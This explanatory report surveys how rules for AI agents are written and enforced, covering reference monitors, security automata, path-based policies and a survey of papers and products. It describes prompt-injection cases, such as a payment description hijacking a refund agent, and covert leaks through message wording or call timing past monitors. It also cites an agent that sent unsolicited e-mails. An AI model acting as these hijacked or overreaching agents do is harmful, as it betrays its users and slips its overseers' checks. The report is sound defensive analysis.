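# Design choices in writing and enforcing rules for AI agents

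## The five choices, and three meanings of independence

An AI agent is a large language model that pursues a task by calling tools, step by step. A tool is a function that fetches information, such as the contents of an inbox, or changes something in the world, such as a bank balance. Because tool calls have consequences, people who build or use agents write policies, which are sets of rules about what an agent may, must or must not do.

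Whoever sets up a policy makes five choices: who writes the rules, how narrow they are, how they are enforced while the agent runs, what form they take, and when they become fixed. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) drew up this list in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, where they surveyed papers, products and security plugins. They call the five dimensions "orthogonal" at the start of their analysis and "highly correlated" at the end. Both statements can be true, because independence has more than one meaning.

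### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes how a model uses tools. The developer gives the model a description of each tool and its inputs. When a step needs a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the loop hits a limit. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the fields of a tool call as an identifier, the tool's name and an input. For a call to `send_email`, the input would contain a recipient, a subject and a body.

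The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its context and carries out its tool calls. United Nations University also counts keeping state and resuming work among the harness's functions. A check in the harness covers only the calls that the harness carries out. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and a call to one of these has usually finished before the developer's software receives any record of it. The developer can withhold the tool but cannot use the harness to vet each call.

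Agents can go wrong with or without an attacker. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, an e-mail or a calendar invitation, and the agent reads it and wrongly treats it as an instruction. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on a system for enforcing policies, also cites a case with no attacker. After a search returned "not found", a web-browsing agent collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited e-mails.

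### The path of one tool call

Operating systems have long used a reference monitor to control untrusted programs. This is a component that must approve every action before it runs. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a reference monitor that his own company built for agents and traces a single e-mail through it.

The model proposes a call to `email.send` with the address a@x.com, the subject "hi" and the body "ok". The same proposal can arrive in slightly different shapes, and Fatmi gives three, which differ in the order of the fields, a stray space and an empty extra field. The monitor reduces all three to one standard form and computes a fingerprint of it. It then evaluates the standard form, A, against the policy, P, and the current state of the system, S, which includes such things as spending totals and human approvals. There are three possible verdicts: permit, defer and deny. The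 action goes ahead on one condition:

Execute(A) if and only if Eval(A, P, S) = PERMIT

In the trace the verdict is "defer", which suspends the e-mail until something changes, such as a person approving it. The monitor records the verdict with the policy version and a digest of the state. An approval changes S, and the monitor then evaluates the call again, so the verdict can still be "deny" if someone has tightened the policy in the meantime. The component that sends the e-mail accepts only a signed permit tied to the fingerprint of that exact call. If the monitor crashes or times out, the e-mail is not sent.

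Sapien instead returns the denial to the agent with the reason, so that the agent can try another way. Tiffany and colleagues chose this because referring every blocked call to the user shifts the work of enforcement onto a person. Both designs assume that the agent can't get the same result without the monitored tool. For example, a monitor on `send_email` doesn't stop an agent that can also send mail from the shell.

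### The values each choice can take

Many rules have no monitor to enforce them. A user who types "never write to clients" into an agent's instructions has also made a policy, but only the model's own compliance prevents a proposed e-mail from being sent. Wang and colleagues' scheme covers rules with and without a monitor.

| Choice | Values in the UCLA scheme |
|---|---|
| Author | end user, developer, administrator, security expert, language model |
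| Granularity | coarse (all actions of a class), medium (one tool or resource), fine (one action or argument), dynamic |
| Enforcement | self-compliance, judge model, framework hook, deterministic engine, operating system or platform |
| Representation | prose, configuration file, policy language, program code, permission list |
| Timing | static (before deployment), session (at its start), dynamic (during the run or for one task) |

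An invented rule makes the values concrete: an office assistant may e-mail people outside the company only if the user has named them.

The employee who uses the assistant, the programmer who built it, or the company's IT department could write this rule, or a language model could draft it for a person to review. The scheme leaves out the company that trained the model, which also writes rules and so belongs on the list as a sixth author. OpenAI, for example, publishes its rules as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), every instruction has a level of authority. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules, but they can change a larger set of defaults. Some of the guidance is specifically for agents, such as preferring reversible actions and keeping side effects in proportion to the goal. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document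 but concedes that they do not yet fully reflect it. The closest enforcement value in the table is self-compliance, although here the rule reaches the model through training as well as through its instructions.

Several authors can write rules for one agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a file of prose instructions, a list of blocked commands and a mechanism for running the developer's own checks. Wang and colleagues record each as a separate policy layer with its own author and method of enforcement. The five choices describe a single layer, so one product may involve three sets of choices.

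A coarse version of the office rule would put the assistant in read-only mode. A medium one would switch `send_email` on or off, and a fine one would test the recipient. Sapien adds rules about sequences of calls, such as permitting a reply only after the agent has read the message it answers. The fourth value in the survey's list, "dynamic", covers rules that a system generates while the agent runs. Because "dynamic" describes when a rule is created rather than how narrow it is, it fits better under timing, and a sequence of calls makes a better fourth level.

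Wang and colleagues rank the enforcement values roughly by reliability, using their own judgement rather than measurements. In self-compliance, which ranks lowest, the rule sits in the agent's instructions, where a prompt injection can contradict it. A judge model is a second language model that decides whether an action fits the rules. A deterministic engine is ordinary software outside the model that always gives the same verdict for the same input. Framework hooks, ranked just below engines, are points where the harness runs a developer's code, for example before each tool call. That code may be a plain comparison or a call to a judge model, so this value overlaps with its neighbours.

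The operating system or platform is at the top. For the office rule, this could be a mail server that refuses to send mail from the assistant's account to outside addresses. The server receives the account and the address but not the conversation, so it cannot determine whom the user named. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) describe the same gap for a request to "investigate the failed deployment", which reaches the lower layers as file reads, new processes and network connections.

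### One rule in four forms

In prose, the office rule takes one sentence:

> Do not e-mail anyone outside the company unless the user has named that person.

A configuration line for a company with the domain northgate.example might be:

```
send_email.to: allow "*@northgate.example", otherwise ask
```

In a simple policy language that refuses whatever it does not permit:

```
permit send_email
when each r in recipients:
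     r.domain == "northgate.example" or r in session.named_by_user
```

And as a check in a program:

```
def may_send(args, user_messages):
    recipients = args["to"] + args.get("cc", []) + args.get("bcc", [])
    named = addresses_in(user_messages)   # only what the user typed
    return all(r.endswith("@northgate.example") or r in named
               for r in recipients)
```

These four versions of the rule permit different e-mails, although they look equivalent. The table assumes that a judge model applies the prose version, and that the program's address finder also fills the list in the policy-language version.

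| Situation | Prose | Configuration line | Policy language or program |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: "Send the quote to dana@harbor.example" | permit | ask | permit |
| User: "Send the quote to Dana" (address in the contacts) | permit | ask | deny |
| User: "Don't send dana@harbor.example anything yet" | deny | ask | permit |
| A web page asks for a copy to an unknown address | deny, unless the page sways the judge | ask | deny |

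A rule written in prose keeps the ordinary meaning of "named". It covers Dana even without an address, accounts for "don't", and applies to calendar invitations as well as e-mails. But two readers may disagree about "reply to everyone on this thread", and a language model reading the rule may be misled by a planted sentence saying that the user has already approved an address. Ordinary software cannot apply the rule until someone translates it.

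The configuration line checks for "outside the company" but not "named by the user", because its author wrote the pattern before the user typed anything. It gives the same answer in all four situations, so the rule depends on whether the person who has to click is paying attention. It also checks only the `to` field, so a blind copy to an outsider gets through. Sapien's language also leaves an argument unconstrained if the rule doesn't mention it.

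The policy-language version expresses both halves, provided that something else fills `session.named_by_user`. Many policy languages have no such variable, because they judge each request by itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires rules that can depend on earlier events in the session, such as one that forbids an action once the agent has read a finance document, and says current languages can't express them without extension. Sapien's language does carry information from one call to the next, but it handles names differently. Before the run, a language model reads the user's request and writes the permitted address into a policy for that task alone. If the user asks the agent to summarise a file and mail it to Alice, the policy allows only Alice's address as the recipient.

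The program does the most and is the hardest to review. It ignores text the agent has read elsewhere, so an address on a web page never counts as one the user named, and it catches hidden copies. But it treats every address the user typed as a permission, including one the user said not to use and one in a thread the user pasted in. A programmer could repair this by having the code ask a judge model only whether the user asked for mail to go to this address. Tiffany and colleagues allow such questions inside a policy. In their design, an answer can only narrow what the other checks permit, so a tricked judge cannot allow anything those checks forbid.

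### Two things called "dynamic"

Suppose an administrator writes a permanent rule that the assistant may send at most twenty outside e-mails a day. Wang and colleagues would call this policy static, because nobody changes it after deployment. Fatmi would call it dynamic, because whether an e-mail is allowed depends on how many have already been sent. Now suppose a language model writes a fixed list of permitted tools for one task. Wang and colleagues would call the list dynamic, because it was created for that task, while Fatmi would call it static, because whether an action is allowed depends only on the action itself.

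Fatmi's notation, Eval(A, P, S), separates dynamic policies from stateful rules. A policy is dynamic in the survey's sense when P changes. A rule is stateful when its verdict depends on S, meaning earlier calls or data, even if the rule itself never changes. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) has "dynamic" in its title but mostly describes statefulness at run time. Its system labels data when the agent opens it, never lowers the session's recorded sensitivity, and runs three checks before each tool call that can revoke the session.

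The difference matters most when an attacker controls something that the agent reads. In Sapien, the model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. Data from the run enters later, as input to checks that are already in place, so an attacker can alter that input but not the checks. Sapien makes one deliberate exception. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks on an online to-do list, Sapien first permits the agent only to fetch that page, then generates more rules from its contents. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore shape the rules. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user has delegated the task to the page. That is reasonable for a private list, but less so for one that many people can edit.

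Outsiders can also affect the outcome of a fixed rule by changing the data it checks. If the office harness added every address in the inbox to `session.named_by_user`, an outsider could get onto the list by sending an email, even though the text of the rule hadn't changed.

Statefulness also weakens one argument for writing new rules for each task. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a static policy for a general-purpose assistant cannot handle a tool such as `send_money` well. If the policy permits the tool, an agent asked only to summarise an inbox can be tricked into theft; if it forbids the tool, the agent cannot make a legitimate refund. Their argument holds for rules that can refer only to the tool. The office rule never changes, but it permits different actions for different requests because it refers to what the user typed. This works because ordinary code can find an e-mail address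 in a message. Code has no comparable test for which actions "sort out my travel" calls for, so such requests make a much stronger case for writing a policy per task.

The line between P and S depends partly on how permissions are recorded. Suppose the user adds halfway through, "send it to Omar as well", and gives his address. In the policy-language version, the address is added to a list and the rule stays the same. If the permitted addresses are in the configuration file, someone has to edit the rule. The assistant ends up with the same permissions either way, but the two versions differ in who may make the change and whether the records show it as a new version of the policy.

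### Three meanings of independence

The five choices are conceptually independent if a person can state the value of each without mentioning another. Reading the definitions is enough to check this. For example, "the IT department wrote it" does not by itself imply that the rule is prose or that it is code. The survey's "dynamic" granularity fails the test because it is defined in terms of timing.

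The five choices are logically independent if every combination of values is possible. One working system proves that a combination is possible, but proving one impossible takes an argument, because a lack of examples may only mean that nobody has tried. For example, software cannot apply the sentence about outsiders as written, but in Sapien the user writes prose, a language model translates it, and software applies most of the result by plain comparison. Whether this combines prose rules with a deterministic engine depends on whether "representation" means what the person wrote or what the engine reads. Similarly, the mail server cannot tell whom the user named, but the harness could, with some work, pass that information along. Theory is needed to determine what a monitor can never enforce, however much information it receives.

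Statistical independence is a claim about the systems people actually build: knowing one choice does not help to predict another. For any two choices X and Y and any values x and y,

P(X = x and Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y)

The answer depends on whether one counts products or policy layers, and whether one includes research prototypes or only software in use. The survey's values for the five choices allow 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 1,500 combinations, but the survey codes only 35 entries, so nearly all combinations would be missing even if designers chose at random. Testing claims about pairs of choices takes far less data than testing claims about all five.

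If two values logically conflict, they never occur together, so the conflict shows up in the data as long as both values are in use. But a rare pair is not necessarily a contradictory one. It may be rare because it is expensive, because the people who would want it cannot program, or because later products copied early ones that did something else. One choice can also predict another without the reverse being true. If end users only ever wrote prose, we could infer a rule's representation from knowing that an end user wrote it, but a prose rule could still come from anyone. The cause of an association matters more to a designer than its strength, because a better tool can separate choices that go together out of habit or lack of skill, but not choices that contradict each other.

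## What theory says can be enforced

Computer scientists worked out much of the theory of enforcement before AI agents existed. They studied what one program can guarantee by watching another, which they treated as a black box that produces a sequence of actions. An agent fits that description, so their results apply almost unchanged.

### What a monitor can guarantee by refusing

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that observe each step a program is about to take and whose only power is to stop it. Firewalls and reference monitors are examples. The paper proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens", and so cannot enforce duties, which have the form "this eventually happens".

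The proof depends on three conditions. A run is a sequence of actions, and p is the test that the monitor applies to a run.

1. The rule must judge each run by itself, because the monitor only ever observes one run. A set of runs complies exactly when p holds for each of them.
2. If p fails for a finite run, it fails for every continuation of that run. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation through in the hope that a later step will repair it.
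3. If p fails for an endless run, it already fails for some finite beginning of that run. Otherwise there would be no moment at which the monitor should act.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. "Answer every customer" does not meet them, because however long an assistant has kept a customer waiting, it may still answer in the next step. No finite run breaks the rule, and stopping the assistant would only guarantee that no answer comes. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a payment. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing. Tiffany and colleagues concede that Sapien has the same limitation. If planted text persuades the agent to abandon its task, there is no forbidden call to block.

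A deadline turns the duty into a safety property, because a monitor can recognise when 24 hours have passed without an answer. But the monitor can't stop time from passing. Schneider considers a similar case, a limit on how long a user may wait for a resource, and concludes that the limit is enforceable if it is set in program steps but not if it is set in seconds. Enforcing a step limit doesn't ensure an answer, though. If the assistant must answer within twenty tool calls, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the assistant in time, which leaves the customer without an answer.

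For the rules it can enforce, the monitor needs very little machinery. Schneider describes it as a security automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, in which each arrow carries a test on the next action. His first example forbids sending after a file read. Here it is for an agent that must not send anything once it has read a confidential file:

```
              read_confidential
--> [ NOT READ ] -------------> [ READ ]
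     |        ^                  |    ^
     +--------+                  +----+
   any other call          any call but send
```

The monitor starts in the left-hand state and follows the arrows. When no arrow fits the proposed call, it refuses.

| Proposed call | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| send the weekly newsletter | NOT READ | permit | NOT READ |
| read the salary file | NOT READ | permit | READ |
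| read the calendar | READ | permit | READ |
| send a colleague a lunch invitation | READ | refuse | – |

Schneider's monitors end the whole run at this point. Agent systems more often refuse only that call and let the agent try something else, as Sapien does. Schneider also considered this response and found that letting monitors choose between refusing a call and ending the run does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

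In the last row of the table, a rule meant to keep salaries confidential also blocks a lunch invitation. No monitor can enforce exactly what the company wants, because confidentiality fails the first condition. Suppose the agent writes "see you at three" if a merger is going ahead and "see you at four" if it is off. The e-mail leaks the secret, but a monitor that sees "see you at three" can't detect this without knowing what the agent would have written if the merger were off. Whether information has leaked depends on runs that never took place, so a monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, which prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. Tiffany and colleagues likewise accept that a hijacked agent could signal through the timing or order of calls its policy permits.

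The guarantee also depends on the tests in the diagram. "Send" must cover every way of sending, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system. For agents, the hard case is a tool such as `run_python`, whose argument is an arbitrary program. Testing the arguments of `send_money` is easy, but testing whether a program sends money requires analyzing the program. An agent's final reply to the user isn't a tool call, so a monitor on tools never checks it.

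Schneider's result implies that an administrator can add a monitor to an agent without reading the developer's rules, and both sets of prohibitions will still hold. An action goes ahead only if every monitor permits it, and removing possible runs never breaks a safety property. The agent may become useless, though, because even a rule that forbids everything satisfies every prohibition.

### Monitors that can hold actions back

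In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed monitors that, besides refusing actions, can suppress them so that they have no outside effect, and can insert actions of their own. They call these monitors edit automata. They required such a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run that already obeys the rule equivalent to the original.

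Suppose that every batch of outside e-mails must end with an entry in an audit log. The agent proposes two e-mails and then the log entry. A monitor that can only refuse actions can't enforce this rule without blocking legitimate batches, because if it permits the first e-mail, the agent may never write the entry. An edit automaton instead holds each e-mail and tells the agent that the call succeeded. It releases the two e-mails and the log entry, in order, only when the agent proposes the entry.

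This technique enforces what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when there are infinitely many moments at which everything so far is in order. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some duties, such as "any run that does something must eventually perform an audit". The monitor lets nothing take effect until the audit happens, but it doesn't make the agent perform the audit. It could insert a missing action that is mechanical, but it can't compose a good answer to a customer.

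Many duties still cannot be enforced. "Close every support ticket you open" resembles the audit rule, but a monitor can't enforce it because an agent may always open a new ticket before closing the last one. The agent can eventually close every ticket and still always have one open, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could release the actions. Ligatti and colleagues make this argument about programs that open and close resources, and find that the rule is enforceable only if there is a single resource.

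A more practical limit is that the monitor can't always simulate an action while it decides whether to allow it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot simulate sending an e-mail, wait for the reply, check what the program does with the reply and then decide not to have sent the e-mail. This matters more for agents than for most programs, because an agent usually chooses its next call by reading the result of the last one. The monitor can hold an outgoing newsletter in a queue, but holding a request for a quotation stalls the task if the remaining steps depend on the price.

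### One refund under four rules

Tiffany and colleagues use one request, "refund the person who sent me money last week", to show how much a monitor's memory matters. The agent needs two tools, `list_transactions` and `send_money`. Suppose last week's list shows 120 dollars from Mira, whom the user means, and 1 dollar from a stranger named Lund. Lund has taken over the agent with an instruction hidden in the description of his payment.

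A tool allowlist permits the two tools and blocks everything else, so Lund can't make the agent send e-mail. He can still make it send him the whole balance. Limits on arguments could prevent this, but whoever sets them before the agent reads the list doesn't know the name or the amount. They could still cap each payment at 200 dollars, but a rule that checks one call at a time doesn't take earlier payments into account, so the agent can pay Lund 200 dollars repeatedly.

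The stateful rule that Tiffany and colleagues propose requires the agent to read the list first. After that, the agent may pay only someone who sent money in the past week, and only an amount that appears on the list. In their grammar, each test takes a single argument, so the natural way to write the rule checks the recipient and the amount separately. Lund is a sender and 120 dollars is an amount on the list, so the rule allows the agent to pay Lund the 120 dollars listed for Mira. A rule that checks both against the same line would prevent this.

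| Rule | Payments it permits | Worst payment to Lund |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | any amount, to anyone | the whole balance |
| Allowlist with a cap of $200 per payment | up to $200, to anyone, any number of times | the whole balance, in instalments |
| One payment after reading the list, recipient and amount checked separately | $120 or $1, to Mira or Lund | $120 |
| One payment after reading the list, both matched to the same line | $120 to Mira or $1 to Lund | $1 |

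Under the last rule, Lund gets his dollar back and Mira gets nothing. Tighter code would not help, because the user wrote "the person" and two people fit that description. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien permits every target that fits an ambiguous request, and they suggest asking the user to clarify before generating the policy. All four rules also permit the agent to pay nobody, as Schneider's theorem implies.

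### Policies on paths

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) builds a general framework around this kind of memory. A path is the sequence of steps an agent has taken so far. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors list an affiliation with Kyvvu, a company that sells a product based on the framework.

Each policy in the framework is a function:

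π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's registered identity, P the path so far, s\* the proposed next step with its input, and Σ a record shared by all the organisation's agents. (Fatmi's formula uses some of the same letters for other things.) The function returns the probability that the step would violate the policy. It must give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce any decision.

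The shared record covers violations that don't appear in any single agent's path. In the paper's example, a bank must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent has used only permitted tools, so a policy can detect the problem only if something records what both have accessed.

Ordinary access control is a very simple policy in this scheme. Its output, 0 or 1, depends on the agent's identity and the type of action, but not on the path, the input or the shared record. Prompts are described as a special case of the framework in the paper's abstract, but as "not a case at all" in the body. The second description fits the definitions better, because an instruction in a prompt makes some paths less likely but never evaluates a proposed step. Nothing happens when the agent proposes a forbidden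 one.

When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into a single score:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ)

For three policies at 0.2 each, this gives v = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488. Kaptein and colleagues describe v as the probability that the step violates at least one policy. That is correct only if the violations are independent given everything known so far, an assumption they don't state. The true probability is 0.2 if the three policies are always violated together, and 0.6 if no two ever are.

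Rules for agents often overlap. An e-mail that sends a confidential file to an outsider without approval may break three rules at once. The formula overstates the risk when rules overlap. Entering one rule twice, for example, raises the score from 0.2 to 0.36, although the e-mail has not changed. Kaptein and colleagues do recognise that many low scores add up, and that a large set of policies may block a step that no single policy would. A hundred policies at 0.01 each produce a score of 0.634.

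The formula's inputs are also not yet probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues say that Kyvvu's scores express how serious a concern is, and that nobody has calibrated them against actual violations. One sample policy calculates its score by dividing the highest sensitivity level of any data touched so far by the highest possible level. Level 3 out of 5 gives a score of 0.6, which does not mean that an estimated 60 per cent of such e-mails are violations.

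None of this matters for policies that return only 0 or 1. If any of them returns 1, v equals 1 whether or not the policies are independent, so the formula reduces to Schneider's rule that every monitor must agree. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies in practice to be of this kind. They also expect most to need only a few stored values, such as whether a person has given approval, rather than the whole path. In that form, the framework is close to a set of security automata and is well supported by theory.

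### Rules about order or origin need memory

These results let us test whether one design choice restricts another. The clearest example involves granularity and enforcement. Suppose the agent proposes the same e-mail twice, once before reading the confidential file and once after. The rule "no sending after reading" must permit the first and refuse the second. An enforcer whose verdict depends only on the call gives the same answer both times, so it cannot enforce this rule exactly.

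The same argument applies to rules about where data came from, but enforcing them takes more memory. The automaton above needs only one stored bit, while *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of which messages and results may have influenced each action. Needing memory does not in principle make a rule unenforceable, since Basin (2012) lists access rules that depend on history among those that Schneider's monitors can enforce.

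There are two ways around the restriction, and both have drawbacks. An enforcer without memory can forbid sending altogether, which guarantees the weaker rule but stops the agent from sending any mail. Alternatively, another part of the system can keep the memory. If the harness removes the agent's permission to send as soon as the agent opens the file, a plain permission list is enough to enforce a rule about order. The list now records that sending is no longer allowed, so the stateful rule has become a policy that changes during the run. The restriction therefore applies to the enforcement system as a whole, and the component that allows or blocks each action can be as simple as the designer likes.

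### Prose needs an interpreter

A deterministic engine can't apply the prose version of the office rule until someone translates it into tests that a program can finish computing for every possible action. Schneider's automata have such a test on each arrow from one state to another.

Like Sapien, the system built by Palumbo and colleagues can translate a sentence into formal rules, which the engine then enforces. If the translation is wrong, the engine will enforce the wrong rules every time.

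A possible exception is a language model with all randomness switched off, which reads prose directly and could in theory return the same verdict for the same input every time. This would meet one part of the definition of a deterministic engine. But such engines are useful to a reviewer because the reviewer can work out the verdict on a new case from the text of a rule. The model would lack this property, since slightly rewording an e-mail might change its verdict and nothing in the rule would explain why.

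Some rules depend on meaning and cannot be fully translated into code. Tiffany and colleagues consider the request to summarise a file called `notes.md` and e-mail the summary to Alice. The rule "The e-mail must be a faithful summary" meets all of Schneider's conditions, since sending an unfaithful one is a single bad event that nothing later can undo. But nobody knows how to write ordinary code that recognises a faithful summary.

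A designer can still combine such a rule with a deterministic engine, in one of several ways:

- The engine can ask a judge model, as Sapien does. A fooled judge could let any text through, but only in one e-mail to Alice. Palumbo and colleagues also let rules call a classifier. In the framework of Kaptein and colleagues, the judge's answer is one more step in the path, so the policy that reads it remains deterministic.
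- The engine can require a person's approval of the exact text. It then checks only that the approval exists.
- The engine can test something related, for example that every figure in the summary also appears in the notes. This catches invented numbers and passes a summary that leaves out the word "not".

The first two leave the judgement to a model or a person, and the third replaces the rule with an easier one. So a prose rule about meaning can work alongside a deterministic engine, but the engine never decides the part that depends on meaning.

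### A rule written before the task

A rule fixed in advance can't take the user's task into account. Like the office rule, it can refer to state, but state alone is not enough to prevent a wrong refund. Suppose an administrator makes the strictest rule in the refund table permanent, so that after reading the list, the agent may make one payment that matches a payment received in the past week. The next day the user asks only for a summary of the inbox, and a planted e-mail tells the agent to "refund" last week's salary to the employer. The rule permits this because the payment matches a line on the list. A policy written for the summary would have left out `send_money`.

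For an agent with a single purpose this problem disappears, because its author knows the task in advance. There is also a more general exception. Suppose a generator G turns the user's request r into a policy G(r), and an engine applies that policy to an action A in state S. The verdict depends only on A, r and S. A designer can therefore write one fixed policy F that counts the request as part of the state:

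Eval(A, G(r), S) = Eval(A, F, (S, r))

The two versions permit exactly the same actions because F contains the generator. A fixed policy can therefore in principle fit every task, provided that F may include whatever it takes to understand a request. If that is a language model, a reviewer can read all of F and still not know what it will permit. If F may contain only ordinary code, it can't handle requests such as "sort out my travel". What a fixed rule can do depends more on its form and on what enforces it than on when it is written.

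### Who writes the rule

Eval(A, P, S) doesn't take the policy's author as an input, so the same text gets the same verdicts whether a security expert or an end user submits it. Logically, either of them could write program code or prose. In practice, a security expert doesn't have time to write a new policy for each of a thousand sessions, and many end users don't have the skill to program.

Schneider assumes that the watched program cannot alter the monitor's rules or its stored state. If an agent can rewrite the rules that bind it, whoever hijacks the agent can permit anything. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) calls this the authorship hazard and studies it in dataspaces, where organisations exchange data under agreements that software checks. In its design, an agent may draft a rule, but the rule binds only after a person approves it, and the agent cannot produce the approval.

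By this standard, the language model that writes Sapien's policies is an author, because its rules take effect without anyone's approval. It is protected because it normally doesn't read the content that might hijack the agent. The drafting agent in Lee and Lee's setting lacks this protection, because it inspects the data it writes rules for, and an attacker can hide an instruction in a column name. Human approval doesn't fully solve this, because the agent still influences what the person reads and approves. The danger comes from an attacker who can reach both the agent and the writer of its rules, so a language model can be a safe author where no attacker can reach both.

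Lee and Lee also show that an author can change what a rule allows without changing its text. They made 90 edits to a data-sharing agreement and evaluated each edited version on 344,512 requests. Six of the edits only reclassified a data field, leaving the policy's wording unchanged. All six changed what the agreement authorised, but a tool that compares versions of the policy text passed all of them.

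## Surveys of how existing systems combine the choices

Most combinations of the five choices are possible in theory, but existing systems use only some of them. The UCLA survey has the most direct evidence of which ones, because it classifies research papers, products and plugins by the same scheme.

### The sample and the coding

Wang and colleagues collected 59 academic papers, 21 widely used agent products and 26 security plugins, up to April 2026. The papers came from the leading conferences in security, systems, machine learning, software engineering and language processing from 2022 onwards, and from preprints. Information on the products came from public documents such as manuals, engineering blogs and incident reports. The survey covers only mechanisms in which a person takes part, even just by typing the task, so it excludes fully automatic defences.

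They sorted these mechanisms into five categories. Three are common in products: limits on what the agent can reach (16 of 21 products), approval of individual actions (15) and written policies (14). The other two, trust labels on data (eight papers) and automatic checks of each action against the user's request (five papers), appear in no product. The five choices describe only the written policies. The survey's main table on policies has 35 rows, drawn from 13 papers, 14 production entries and 8 plugins.

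Two researchers separately coded a random fifth of the papers and systems, then settled on a common scheme. One of them coded the rest, and the other did spot checks. They don't report how often they agreed, so readers can't tell how much another team's table would differ. This matters because some values require judgement. For example, "Author" is whoever the coder expects to write the policy, since nobody observed who actually wrote one.

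### Papers and products choose differently

The counts below follow the survey's lists of named examples wherever a stated total disagrees with its list.

| Choice | 13 papers | 14 production entries |
|---|---|---|
| Author | developer or administrator 8, language model 4, security expert 1 | developer or administrator 8, end user 4, security expert 2 |
| Granularity | one tool 5, one argument 5, generated during the run 3 | mostly one tool; one argument 3 |
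| Enforcement | deterministic engine 8, judge model 4, hook 1 | deterministic engine 5, hook 3, operating system or platform 3, self-compliance 2, judge model 1 |
| Representation | policy language most common | configuration file most common |
| Timing | static 9, dynamic 4 | static 11, session 3 |

None of the papers have end users write the rules, and self-compliance appears only in products and plugins. No product in the table has a language model write the rules. Only papers describe systems that generate policies for a task.

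Wang and colleagues call prose with self-compliance the predominant form of policy enforcement in industry, but their table doesn't support this. They count self-compliance in 5 of 14 production entries but name only four examples. Two of those, the instructions embedded in agent "skills" and the planning instructions of the programming agent Devin, have no row in the table, which leaves 2 rows of 14. Even a count of 5 would only equal the count for deterministic engines. Products use every kind of enforcement in the scheme, and self-compliance is one of the rarer kinds.

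### Who gets the weakest enforcement

According to Wang and colleagues, the form a rule takes and the way it is enforced vary with who writes it. End users write prose and have to rely on the agent to comply, while developers write configuration or code that deterministic engines enforce. The most reliable layers require programming skill or administrator rights, so they conclude that end users have "no on-ramp".

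They don't cross-tabulate the choices or measure the association between them. The following cross-tabulation was calculated for this report from their 35 rows, using their prose descriptions to classify each one.

| Expected author | Self-compliance | Judge model | Hook | Deterministic engine | Operating system or platform | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
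| Developer or administrator | 0 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| Security expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Language model | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 3 | 5 | 7 | 17 | 3 | 35 |

One paper, AgentGuardian, appears in the survey under both judge models and hooks, and counts here as a judge model.

All three cases of self-compliance belong to end users: Claude Code's file of prose instructions, the rules files of Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), and cursor-security-rules, a plugin whose rules go into a Cursor rules file. The survey's discussion of enforcement doesn't mention the plugin, so it is included here because its table entry matches Cursor's.

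A deterministic engine enforces the rules in the other two end-user rows. One row is Claude Code's list of blocked commands, such as `curl`. The other is the set of flags that users of Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, can set to allow or deny particular tools for a session.

The phi coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no properties go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each always accompanies the other. For the properties "an end user writes the rule" and "the rule relies on self-compliance", it is

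φ = (3 × 30 − 2 × 0) / √(5 × 30 × 3 × 32) = 90 / 120 = 0.75

The 3 and the 2 are the numbers of end-user rows with and without self-compliance, and the 0 and the 30 are the corresponding numbers for all other rows. The four totals are under the square root. If the two properties were independent, we would expect about 0.4 end-user rows with self-compliance rather than 3. If the plugin is coded incorrectly, phi falls to 0.60.

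The association between end-user authorship and self-compliance is strong, but it runs mainly in one direction. In this sample, end users wrote every rule that relies on self-compliance, but only three of the five rows with end-user rules rely on it. The other two rows contradict the claim that end users cannot reach anything better.

The evidence that other authors do better than end users also depends on what counts as deterministic. Their rules are enforced by a deterministic engine or the operating system in 18 of 30 rows, compared with 2 of 5 for end users, which is a small gap given how few rows there are. If hooks also count as deterministic, the first figure rises to 25 of 30 and the second stays the same. One argument for counting them is that *ActPlane* (2026), a paper on enforcing policies through the operating system, groups Claude Code's hooks with the approval policies of OpenAI's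 programming agent Codex and with AgentSpec, a policy language from a research group, as a single layer of deterministic pattern matching. Wang and colleagues classify hooks separately.

### Why a significance test would mislead

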